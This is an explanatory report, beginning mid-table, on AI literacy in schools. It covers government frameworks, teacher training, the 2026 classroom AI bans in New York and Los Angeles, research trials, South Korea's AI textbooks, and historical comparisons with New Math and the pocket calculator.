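| Published | June 2026 | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Written for | Schools | Applicants for federal education grants | Workers, employers and trainers |
| Kind of AI | All kinds, including recommendation systems | All kinds | Mainly generative AI |
| What people should learn | Engage with, create with, manage and shape AI | Engage with, create with, manage and design AI | Understand, explore, direct and evaluate AI, and use it responsibly |
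| Force | Voluntary | Applies when attached to a grant competition | Voluntary |

All three frameworks expect people to check what AI produces and to remain responsible for how they use it. They differ most on whether to use AI at all. The European framework treats refusing to use AI as a responsible choice that pupils should learn to make, while the Labor Department assumes that every worker will need AI and concentrates on using it well.

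Wineburg's doubt is therefore partly out of date, since officials on both sides of the Atlantic now share most of a definition. But the shared part is so general that a teacher could meet it by spending a term on either prompts or bias. England's 1990 computing requirements were just as broad, and teachers who lacked training reduced them to spreadsheets and slides.

### Which parts will date

Some of the European activities are already becoming outdated. In one, pupils match tools to tasks, such as "AI for summarising, search engines for research". That distinction was blurred before the framework came out, because the main search engines were already putting AI-written answers above their links and chatbots could search the web.

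Advice on prompts can go out of date even faster. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase soon appeared in many guides to prompting. In June 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported that with newer models, which reason step by step without being asked, such instructions gave little benefit and made answers slower. The Labor Department's framework includes prompting techniques, but it also lists habits that should last longer, such as giving the background to a request and saying who the result is for.

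The department knows that its framework will become outdated and promises regular updates. It also asks training providers to build in ways to change content quickly, a principle it calls "design for agility", according to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). Online courses are easier to update than textbooks.

The European framework also teaches, as basic knowledge, the disputed claim that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would count as understanding. A pupil who hears that a chatbot doesn't understand anything may also wrongly conclude that it can't solve a hard problem. The advice not to talk about chatbots as if they were people is easier to defend.

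### Who is training the teachers

Gecker and Bynum reported that 37 states had published AI guidance for schools by August 2026. Guidance does not require anyone to teach anything. Even California's 2024 law, which TeachLab's notes describe as the first to mandate AI literacy lessons, requires a state commission to consider the subject when it next revises the frameworks for mathematics, science and history, on the regular schedule.

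The federal government has even less power over lessons. The Education Department's definition belongs to a "supplemental priority", which the secretary can attach to existing grant competitions as a condition, a way to earn extra points or a sign of interest. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that this is not a regulation, a mandate or a new programme. More than 300 people and organisations commented, and some asked for national standards, but the department declined, saying that families and those closest to pupils should decide what suits each age.

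Utah has gone further than most states. In 2024 its board of education hired Matt Winters as the first full-time state official for AI in schools, and over the past year he led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in Utah's public schools. The training first covers how AI works, bias, invented facts, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then take courses on particular tools. An eight-person team also travelled the state giving more than 150 sessions, funded by a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider (about $3,300 a session).

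New Math's federal institutes reached at most about 2% of elementary teachers, but a visiting team can teach far less in one session than the institutes taught in a summer. Utah's figures cover only attendance, so they don't show what teachers learned or whether their lessons changed.

National figures are patchier. RAND, a research organisation, found that 48% of American school districts had given teachers some training in AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The figure includes districts that ran a single workshop as well as those that ran a long course. Gecker and Bynum report that most teachers and teenagers now use AI for schoolwork but have mostly taught themselves.

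AI companies are filling some of the gap. According to TeachLab, Google has committed more than $40 million to AI literacy, and OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA have similar programmes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also train school staff to use their own products. Computer makers had similar motives when they helped equip American schools in the 1980s.

The largest joint effort is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers, a union, launched in July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, which would be about $58 per teacher if it had no other money. Its *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets binding rules for any AI company the academy works with, and the preamble includes the line "Teachers are not beta testers." The rules cover privacy and safety, but the companies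 still have an interest in teachers learning their products and are unlikely to pay for lessons on when not to use them.

The European framework is also linked to industry through one of its supporters, CodeAI, a non-profit funded largely by technology companies. CodeAI ran the Hour of Code and was called Code.org until recently. Its subject has changed with employers' needs, but its basic message is still, as in 2013, that every pupil needs the new skill.

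### China and Estonia

China put AI into its national curriculum before ChatGPT existed. The education ministry's 2017 standards for upper secondary schools included AI, and its 2022 standards for grades 1 to 9 added a unit on AI and the "smart society" for lower secondary pupils. In late 2024 the ministry set a goal for nearly all schools to be teaching AI by 2030, thirteen years after the first standards.

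Since September 2025, Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight class hours of AI a year, which is less than one lesson a month. Under the 2025 guidance from China's education ministry, young children get to know AI, older ones learn how it works and the oldest build things with it. The guidance bars primary pupils from using open-ended chatbots on their own.

Estonia started by bringing chatbots into schools. Its national programme, *TI-Hüpe* ("AI Leap"), is a partnership between the state and private companies that began in September 2025, with plans to reach about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers. Officials negotiated access to commercial tools, including a version of ChatGPT for education, and trained teachers to use them in ordinary subjects. They planned to add about 38,000 more pupils in the next stage. The name recalls *Tiigrihüpe* ("Tiger Leap"),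 the 1990s programme that put computers and the internet into Estonian schools.

China's lessons on how AI works should go out of date slowly, but a ministry can write them into a syllabus long before teachers are ready to teach them. Estonia can reach pupils quickly because it has only a few thousand teachers to train at a time, but its programme depends on companies that change their products and prices. PISA will assess media and AI literacy in 2029 and may offer a first comparison between countries. The results will come no earlier than 2030.

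### The European duty to train staff

The EU's AI Act contains another definition, written for workplaces. It describes AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people use AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities and risks. From February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Schools that used AI software had to do this for their teachers, but the article did not cover lessons for pupils.

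In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from organisations and asking governments to encourage AI literacy instead. Europe's data protection authorities objected. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the national governments amended before it took effect in July 2026. Summaries written before then, such as the essay *We finally have a definition*, describe the original duty and may not reflect what employers must do now.

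### A map with a country called "Mail"

Before the 2026 school year, teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, watched instructor Amanda Bickerstaff ask an AI tool to "create a map of the world." The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and showed a country called "Africa" in place of Libya. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, a company that trains teachers and helps districts write AI policies, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

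South Carolina has no official AI guidance, so the district, with 50,000 pupils, was writing its own. In focus groups, it had already learned that pupils were using AI everywhere without instruction and wanted clear rules. The course it then planned for middle and high school pupils warns that chatbots can make up studies and that companies may store what pupils type. It tells them to "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI".

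The map is a good demonstration because anyone can see that it is wrong without special knowledge. That is also its weakness, because misspelled labels are among the first errors that developers fix. Google advertised accurate lettering when it released its image generator Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, eight months before the Charleston session. A teacher who repeats the demonstration with a better tool may get a map with every country named correctly, and pupils could reasonably conclude that the problem is solved.

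Even while it works, the map may teach pupils that AI's mistakes look silly, so they may trust an answer that looks polished. The old checklist for web pages had the same fault. A neat map can still show an old border or put a city in the wrong place, and only someone who knows some geography or checks an atlas will notice.

The habit of checking also becomes harder to keep up as AI improves. If a third of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a pupil who checks 20 of them is almost certain to find a mistake. If one in 50 is wrong, there is a 67% chance that she will find none (0.98 to the power of 20), and she may reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time. The remaining errors could still matter, for example if one concerned a drug dose. Few people will follow the advice to "always verify" for long, so pupils also need to judge which answers are worth checking.

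That judgement should stay useful after the map example is out of date, and so should the habit of checking answers against an independent source. Kristina Yamada of Utah's board of education gives another example that does not depend on silly mistakes. She would tell older pupils that they can use ChatGPT to write code, but must be able to fix the program when it stops working.

Lessons that don't use chatbots may stay accurate longest. Morales, the technology leader at the Indian Community School in Wisconsin, writes in *Finding Our Way Forward* (2026) that children there as young as seven sort buttons by size, colour or shape and defend their choices. They look for ambiguous buttons that might confuse a machine, which shows them why training data needs clear labels. The exercise will still be accurate in ten years, but it explains an image classifier better than a chatbot, which learns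 mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text. From sixth grade, pupils at the school can use AI tools if a teacher approves their request.

### What trials have measured

Many studies of AI literacy courses ask people how confident they feel before and after. In 2024 the researcher Tomáš Lintner reviewed 16 AI literacy scales and found that 13 relied on people's ratings of their own abilities, while only three tested those abilities.

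Self-ratings can be badly misleading. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy scores judged their own performance less accurately. The study included no teaching, so it can't show that courses cause overconfidence, but it means a rise in confidence is poor evidence that a course worked.

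A better test gives people an AI that is sometimes wrong and records how often they accept its mistakes and how often they reject its correct answers. Someone who never trusts AI will catch every mistake but gain nothing from the correct answers. A lesson that shows only errors could push pupils toward that kind of distrust, and a researcher who counts only the mistakes they catch could still judge it a success.

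Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, of the University of Tartu in Estonia, ran this kind of test with high school students in 2025. They randomly assigned some to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They accepted the wrong advice in 52.1% of cases. The text did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct advice. The lesson was short, so the result may not hold for a full course, but the text resembles the warnings many schools now give.

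An earlier and larger experiment found that training could make people perform worse. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would mislead them. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who had AI and a short briefing on how to prompt it. The briefing seems to have made consultants more willing to trust the model when they should not have. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it did better than those who did not.

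Lessons in spotting AI-made images have done better in tests. In 2025, Dominique Geissler and colleagues tried five kinds of brief instruction on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback. The best improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real ones. In another 2025 experiment, Katie Gray of the University of Reading and colleagues found that people with ordinary ability to recognise faces identified 31% of AI-made faces. Others given five minutes of training in typical flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, identified 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Newer image generators make fewer of these mistakes than the ones used in the two experiments.

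None of these experiments tested a full school course, and the best classroom evidence for a related skill is still the Nebraska trial of lateral reading. Several commenters on the US Education Department's plans wanted it to pay for district pilots that would measure whether AI lessons work. The department replied that its priority already allows projects to build evidence, and that it would consider how to use the priority in future grants.

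## Why is there a backlash against AI in schools, and how does it compare with earlier ones?

On 2 September 2026, the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced restrictions barring most of their pupils from using AI in class. Officials were still working out what to teach pupils about it.

### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

New York's rule, which lasts one school year, bans software that puts pupils in contact with generative AI from all classes from the city's programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils can use one of five approved products for short periods under a teacher's supervision. One of them, Quill, provides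 15 minutes of close-reading practice a week. Every high school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons about AI each year, far less than Beijing's eight class hours. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide which pupils move up a grade.

The city had been more permissive in March, when its draft guidelines rated uses of AI red, yellow or green and put almost everything pupils might do under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents and campaigners objected, the district shelved the draft, and Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that it had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The moratorium that followed was the city's second ban. New York had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks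 in January 2023, weeks after its release, and lifted the block that May.

The Los Angeles school district blocked AI websites and apps on its laptops and tablets for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils for the 2026–27 school year. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use AI at school under supervision after taking a lesson in "digital citizenship". Staff announced the block at the first meeting of a new school board committee set up to recommend an AI policy. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* that the announcement surprised board members and parents at the meeting. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, largely agreed with the block but did not expect it to be permanent.

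### Chicago's election and Google's ultimatum

In Chicago, the advocacy group Illinois Families for Public Schools asked school board candidates to promise a three-year moratorium on generative AI, for teachers as well as pupils. The pledge also included limits on screen time, a chief privacy officer and a ban on collecting face scans, fingerprints and voiceprints. By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed, according to Chalkbeat's *Should Chicago’s school board ban AI for three years?* (2026).

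Jessica Biggs, who had signed the pledge, won the board's presidency on 3 November. At least five other signatories won seats on the 21-member board, judging by the overnight results in Kelleher (2026), *Chicago School Board Election Results*, and the list in Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates* (2026). The pledge probably did not decide the presidency, since one of Biggs's rivals had signed it too. Debby Pope, who also won, had told Chalkbeat that a complete ban might make it harder to teach children about a technology they already use. Ellen Rosenfeld, who had not signed and won unopposed, was unsure how much power the board has to impose such a ban.

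Opposition to AI in schools crosses party lines. In the midterm campaigns, Republicans and Democrats who disagreed on most issues criticised screens and AI in classrooms, as Altavena (2026) found in *The fight over screens in schools has no political home*.

The sharpest dispute since September has been with Google, whose laptops, email and search engine many American schools use every day. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported that on 3 November the company announced that pupils using its school software would lose Google Search unless their district also gave them its AI tools. The change is due in January and gives schools a single on/off switch for AI. Gonez accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among those who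 accused the company of pressing schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

Los Angeles had reportedly been using another company's software to remove AI summaries from Google's results. It blocked Google's AI features without a formal announcement, which again surprised parents, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). A district that loses Google Search will need a substitute, partly because lateral reading, the best-tested way to teach pupils to judge websites, depends on searching.

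### What parents, teachers and officials fear

Many parents object to very young children talking to software. In *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Walker, 2026), Nicki Petrossi, co-founder of the campaign group Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, repeated one parent's phrase, "the guinea pig generation". New York councilman Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by speaking to an AI program.

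Campaigners tend to hear from people who agree with them, and polls show more mixed opinions than Petrossi's claim that every parent is worried. In a 2025 national poll by PDK International, an association of educators, nearly seven in ten American adults opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades and other personal information. About half, 49%, supported teachers using AI to plan lessons, down from 62% a year earlier.

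Teachers worry most about pupils avoiding the work. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut, 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to develop and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what pupils know. More than half said their school had given them no guidance. These are teachers' impressions, and a teacher is more likely to notice a pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay than one who used a chatbot to understand a difficult chapter. The 57% figure is the most reliable, because those teachers are describing their own difficulty.

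Los Angeles has a particular reason to distrust vendors. In 2024 the district launched a chatbot called Ed, and its developer collapsed within months. Prosecutors later charged the start-up's founder with defrauding investors, and the superintendent resigned during a federal investigation into the contract, according to Chalkbeat. In New York, Mamdani said that AI companies exist to make a profit, whatever they sell, and promised that they would not mine children's data. His officials are switching off the AI in more than 38 programs the city used to allow, or dropping them entirely, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

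### What a ban can take away, and what it can't reach

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Walker that AI helps teachers adapt lessons for pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York's policy partly meets this objection by exempting the technology that disabled pupils are legally entitled to and letting English learners keep other tools they need.

An AI reading test called Amira is a harder case. Young children read aloud to it, and it flags mistakes that a teacher might miss. New Mexico adopted it in 2025, and it flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the previous test. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, former Google executive Jaime Casap treats this drop as proof that the test works, and points out that the old test often flagged children whose first language was not English. But Amira could also be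 flagging fewer children because it misses some who have dyslexia. Finding out would require comparing its results with specialists' diagnoses.

Casap feared that a ban aimed at chatbots would also catch other tools. This had already happened a month before he published, when a senior adviser to New York's mayor said that Amira's AI would be turned off. Casap had assumed that the city's moratorium did not cover Amira, because it listens to children and does not chat with them. Parents had their own reasons for objecting, though. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the test over concerns that the company was training its products on recordings of children's voices, and 35 state lawmakers asked what happened to the recordings.

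Bans are also hard to enforce. Los Angeles cannot stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a district account. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that a few days before classes began, New York teachers still did not know exactly which products the rule covered. Even a poorly enforced ban may be useful if companies want the schools' business back. Some experts told Education Week (2026) that restrictions by large districts can push vendors to remove their most troubling features. Google's announcement suggests that a company with enough power over schools may resist instead.

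### Does classroom AI help pupils learn?

Two small studies account for many of the headlines. In the more hopeful one, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes. Each of 194 students took one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the instructors had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor, the trial covered only two lessons, and the participants were university students who had chosen to study science.

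In the other study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. People often cite the study as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking, which it did not test. Only 18 participants came back for the final session.

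A trial in a Turkish high school gives better evidence about teenagers. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had a version that gave hints that teachers had helped write and did not reveal the answer. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

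| Practice with | Score in practice, compared with textbook group | Score in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. Many had simply asked it for the answer. The result supports teachers' complaint about shortcuts. Design also matters, because the hints removed nearly all of the harm, though they produced no measurable gain in the exam.

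The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which got these problems right only about half the time. Today's models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. That removes one source of harm but makes copying the answer more tempting. This trial therefore can't show whether the 17% would now be larger or smaller.

Trials that combined AI with more teaching have gone better. In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, though the gain in English alone was smaller. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra hours.

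In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested an AI tool for tutors rather than pupils. When a child made a mistake in mathematics, the software suggested what the tutor might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. New York's rules leave room for this kind of use, but Chicago's pledge, which also covers teachers, would stop it for three years.

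Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research that companies had paid for. That fairly describes the evidence on young children using AI themselves, since most good trials involve teenagers or adults. One of the more careful school trials tested a Google tutoring model with 165 pupils in English secondary schools, and Google helped to run it. But a lack of trials is not evidence of harm. A 2026 Brookings Institution report, which the Chicago campaigners cite, concluded that the present risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits". Its researchers based this on interviews, focus groups and a review of existing studies, and did not measure the effect of any classroom tool.

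New York will not settle the question this year. A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and officials is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. Every class up to eighth grade stopped using AI at the same time, so the city has no similar group of children still using it for comparison. New York City Public Schools promises a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school pilots.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

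South Korea's government tried to build AI into school textbooks. In 2023 the education ministry announced digital textbooks that would assess each pupil's level, choose suitable exercises and show the teacher who was struggling. They would start in March 2025 in mathematics, English and computing for selected grades, and spread to more subjects and grades by 2028.

According to the magazine Rest of World, the government spent more than 1.2 trillion won, about $850 million, and publishers spent another 800 billion won. The ministry approved the first 76 textbooks at the end of November 2024, about three months before lessons began, which left no time to test the finished textbooks in ordinary classes for a full term. It had planned to train 150,000 teachers in 2024, but nearly all the teachers in a union survey the following year called the training insufficient.

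Parents in South Korea objected to AI textbooks before the books existed. In 2024 more than 50,000 people signed a petition asking the National Assembly to delay them, mainly because of screen time and the lack of evidence that they worked. That December the opposition, which had a majority, passed a bill to reclassify them from official textbooks to "educational materials". This would have made them optional, because Korean schools have to use an official textbook but not other materials. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, though the education ministry had already agreed to let each school choose whether to use the AI textbooks in the first year.

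About a third of schools signed up for the AI textbooks, with the share ranging from nearly all in the city of Daegu to fewer than a tenth in Sejong. Pupils and teachers complained of technical faults, errors and extra work. In June 2025 South Korea elected a president from the party that had opposed the textbooks, and on 4 August the National Assembly passed the reclassification again. The number of schools using the books fell from 4,095 in the first term to 2,095 in the second.

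Politics may have shortened the programme's life, as it did with France's 1985 computer plan, whose sponsors also lost an election. But two-thirds of schools had declined the textbooks while the government that created them was still in office.

### New Math and AI compared

| | New Math in the United States | AI in American schools | South Korea's AI textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Mathematicians with federal money wrote model books; publishers and districts chose | Companies released products and pupils started using them; districts made rules later | The education ministry |
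| Teachers' preparation | Institutes reached perhaps half of high school mathematics teachers and about 2% of elementary teachers | About half of districts had offered some training by autumn 2024 | Mass training, which most users found insufficient |
| What parents understood | Few could follow the homework | Many have used a chatbot, but few can see what their child asks it or what the company keeps | Many knew the plan and opposed it before launch |
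| Evidence | A large study that began after schools had started buying the books | Several trials, few with young children | No full-term trial of the finished books |
| How long support lasted | About 15 years | A little over three years in New York, between its two bans | Five months as official textbooks |

The backlash against AI most resembles the earlier two in that the material reached ordinary classrooms before most teachers knew what to do with it. Elementary schools are again at the centre of the dispute. Parents' complaints have nearly reversed, from not understanding homework well enough to help with it in the 1960s to worrying now that AI helps too much.

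Support for AI also ended much faster, partly because reversing course is so easy. American districts that gave up New Math had to buy new books, while Los Angeles changed the settings of its web filter. New York has blocked chatbots, allowed them, drafted permissive rules and blocked them again in under four years. Because such a ban is easy to impose and lift, it is weaker evidence of settled public opinion than the "back to basics" movement, during which more than thirty states moved towards minimum standards.

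The backlash against AI differs most from the one against New Math in its target. New Math's critics attacked a syllabus, and when schools removed set theory from the textbooks, children stopped learning it because nobody was teaching it to them at home. Today's critics are attacking a product that pupils can use on their phones after school, so a ban changes lessons but may hardly change homework.

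Classroom AI is also a product whose owner has interests to protect. The School Mathematics Study Group sold its books cheaply, let publishers copy them and could not punish a district that stopped using them, while Google can withdraw a search engine that schools rely on. AI products can record children's voices, which arithmetic books could not, so New Math raised no comparable argument about privacy. The base eight arithmetic that parents complained about in 1973 was the same as in 1963, but a company can fix a fault in its chatbot, or add a new one, during the school term. Critics and defenders of classroom AI may therefore have judged the version they tested correctly, even if their conclusions no longer apply to the one pupils are using.

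South Korea's AI textbooks fit the older pattern better because they were both a syllabus and a product. The ministry had made the software part of the official curriculum, so legislators could vote to remove it.

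## How far do the earlier cases apply to AI?

Officials and school boards chose to adopt New Math and computer literacy courses, so these cases may be a limited guide to AI, which reached pupils without schools choosing it. South Korea's legislators could vote AI out of the official textbooks, but pupils still had chatbots on their phones.

### Technology that schools did not choose

Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, calls AI an "arrival technology". In Phi Delta Kappan, he and the journalist Jesse Dukes contrast this with the usual way a school gets a new tool, in which a committee compares products, a few classes try one, the district buys it and teachers get some training. An arrival technology skips these steps, and pupils, teachers or vendors bring it in on their own. One Oregon teacher who came back from a two-year break in autumn 2023 was puzzled to find her pupils all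 using Microsoft's search engine, Bing, on their Google laptops. They were using it because it gave them free access to GPT-4.

In the 1980s, a district that thought computers were too expensive could wait to buy them. Some pupils learned to use one at home, but their schoolwork changed little. Reich told Boryga (2025), in *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, that schools usually control when a technology arrives because they buy it, and that AI has taken this control away. Pupils also brought phones and laptops to school themselves, but slowly enough for schools to adapt. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, when nearly every American secondary pupil already had a device that could run it.

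However, most of the delay in the earlier cases came after the new curriculum or computers reached schools. Pupils can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but someone still has to train their teachers, rewrite courses and change exams. Reich told Boryga that only about one teacher in 20 reports very good AI training or a very good school policy. The earlier campaigns are still a reasonable guide to this work.

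Delay matters more with AI than it did with earlier technologies. Schools lost little by putting off teaching BASIC, but putting off decisions about AI won't stop it from changing homework. Reich and Dukes point out that poorer schools avoided the craze for interactive whiteboards because they couldn't afford them, but ChatGPT has reached every secondary school in connected countries. Schools can still remove a technology they didn't choose to bring in, as many have done by locking phones in pouches after first allowing them.

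### A machine that can explain things

A chatbot can explain almost any school subject, whereas BASIC did nothing until a pupil wrote a program. That ability matters because New Math failed in elementary schools largely for lack of people who could explain it. The father who marked a correct base eight answer wrong could now photograph the worksheet and ask a chatbot to explain the sixty-fours and eights. His child's teacher could do the same the night before the lesson.

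On the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast, Reich said that smartphones had already connected teenagers to most of the world's information and to any expert they could imagine, and that the effects on education ranged from small to bad. He thinks pupils work mainly because of their relationships with teachers and classmates. Software has offered help buttons for years, and the pupils who press them are mostly those already doing well. He expects AI to help modestly with translation and perhaps with feedback on writing, though some pupils want feedback only from their teacher.

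The trials of AI tutors fit this fairly well, since the better results came where teachers had shaped the tool or guided its use. But the comparison with phones is probably a better guide to the benefits of AI than to its harm. A phone in 2015 could not write a convincing essay on any set topic. Reich himself thinks teachers may now be setting millions fewer minutes of homework because they can't tell who did it, a problem that film and radio never caused for ordinary schoolwork.

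AI's range also makes it unclear what to teach. Reich says working with AI may be a difficult skill that pupils should start practising early. Alternatively, getting an answer may be easy and judging it hard, in which case someone who asks a chatbot about plumbing mostly needs to know about plumbing. He says nobody yet knows which is right. When he visited Google DeepMind, he asked every engineer he could find how to train a junior programmer to work with an AI assistant, and none of them knew. If judging the answer is the hard part, the New Math reformers made the better choice when they responded to the computer by teaching mathematics, even though they carried it out badly.

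### Content that changes during the school year

The mathematics in New Math was the same in 1975 as in 1960, while a lesson on what AI can't do may be wrong within months. This makes the precedent more worrying. New Math's reformers had stable content, federal money and more than a decade, yet most elementary teachers never learned the material. Teaching students about AI will be harder still if it also depends on teachers learning the content first, because that content keeps changing.

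A course can also go out of date because the technology becomes easier to use. Pupils in 1985 had to learn a programming language to make a computer sort a list, and now they can ask in English. Courses on commands or prompts may become unnecessary for the same reason.

The changes also affect how schools can find out what works. Reich, in *What past education technology failures can teach us*, compares today's AI advice to the CRAAP checklist for web pages and expects good evidence to take a decade or more. But web pages in 2019 were much like those in 2004, so a slow study of how people judged them remained useful. The trial in Turkish high schools tested a chatbot that few pupils would now choose. Studies of how people behave, such as whether pupils copy an answer when they can, should stay useful longer than studies of any one product.

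### Two failures chosen in hindsight

New Math and the computer literacy courses are well known partly because they disappointed people. Choosing cases by their outcome introduces selection bias, so these two campaigns can't show how often such efforts fail.

Optimists choose a successful precedent, the calculator. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* recalls a mid-1970s survey in which 72% of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. Mathematics teaching survived and, according to the article, improved, so AI should do the same for other subjects. Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, calls this survivorship bias, arguing that people remember the calculator because it lasted, and that it lasted in the form it did because of particular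 decisions by companies, teachers and politicians.

Reich says he has never found a country, state or city whose schools adopted a new digital technology quickly and gained lasting benefits for pupils. His wider search is better evidence than the failures of New Math and 1980s computer literacy, but school systems seldom measure lasting benefits, so he would have missed any that went unmeasured.

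A success is useful for a different reason, because any factor it shares with the failures can't explain them by itself. The calculator is a good case because, like AI, it reached students without schools choosing to adopt it. In 1976 a school administrator in Princeton worried that schools might ignore the question even though "the kid has them anyway".

### The pocket calculator, 1970 to 1995

The first pocket calculators went on sale in Japan in 1970. Hewlett-Packard's HP-35, a scientific model, cost $395 when it came out in 1972. In 1976 Texas Instruments sold a calculator with a full set of scientific functions for under $30, according to EBSCO's *Calculators in society*, and the simplest calculators cost as little as $8.

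Families bought calculators long before schools used them. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) cites national figures showing that 75% of 9-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one. In a 1979 survey of 194 Missouri teachers, 84% said children should have calculators available in school, but only 35% had used them in a mathematics class. Among primary teachers, 14% had.

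In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended calculators for every grade. State school chiefs were still arguing about it in 1988. Education Week reported that West Virginia's chief wanted pupils to master basic computation first, while Minnesota's sided with the mathematics teachers. The chiefs settled on a statement that backed calculators but also insisted on computational skill. In 1990, teachers reported that 47% of fourth graders had never been asked to use a calculator in mathematics lessons, according to NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, a federal summary of national test data. Only 2% of fourth graders and 34% of eighth graders were allowed to use one in class tests.

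American exams were slow to allow calculators. HuffPost's *The Common High-School Tool That's Banned In College* dates the first state tests that required them to 1986, in Connecticut. The College Board allowed them on the SAT, the main college entrance test, in 1994, 18 years after they became cheap, and required graphing calculators in Advanced Placement calculus in 1995.

Researchers spent much of that time asking whether calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic. About two-thirds of the studies Suydam knew of addressed this question. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons did at least as well as others, even in tests without them, and most of the recent studies found no significant difference. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary teaching, improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except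 the fourth, where heavy use seemed to hold pupils back. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies, and the version published in 2003 found no harm to pupils' skills.

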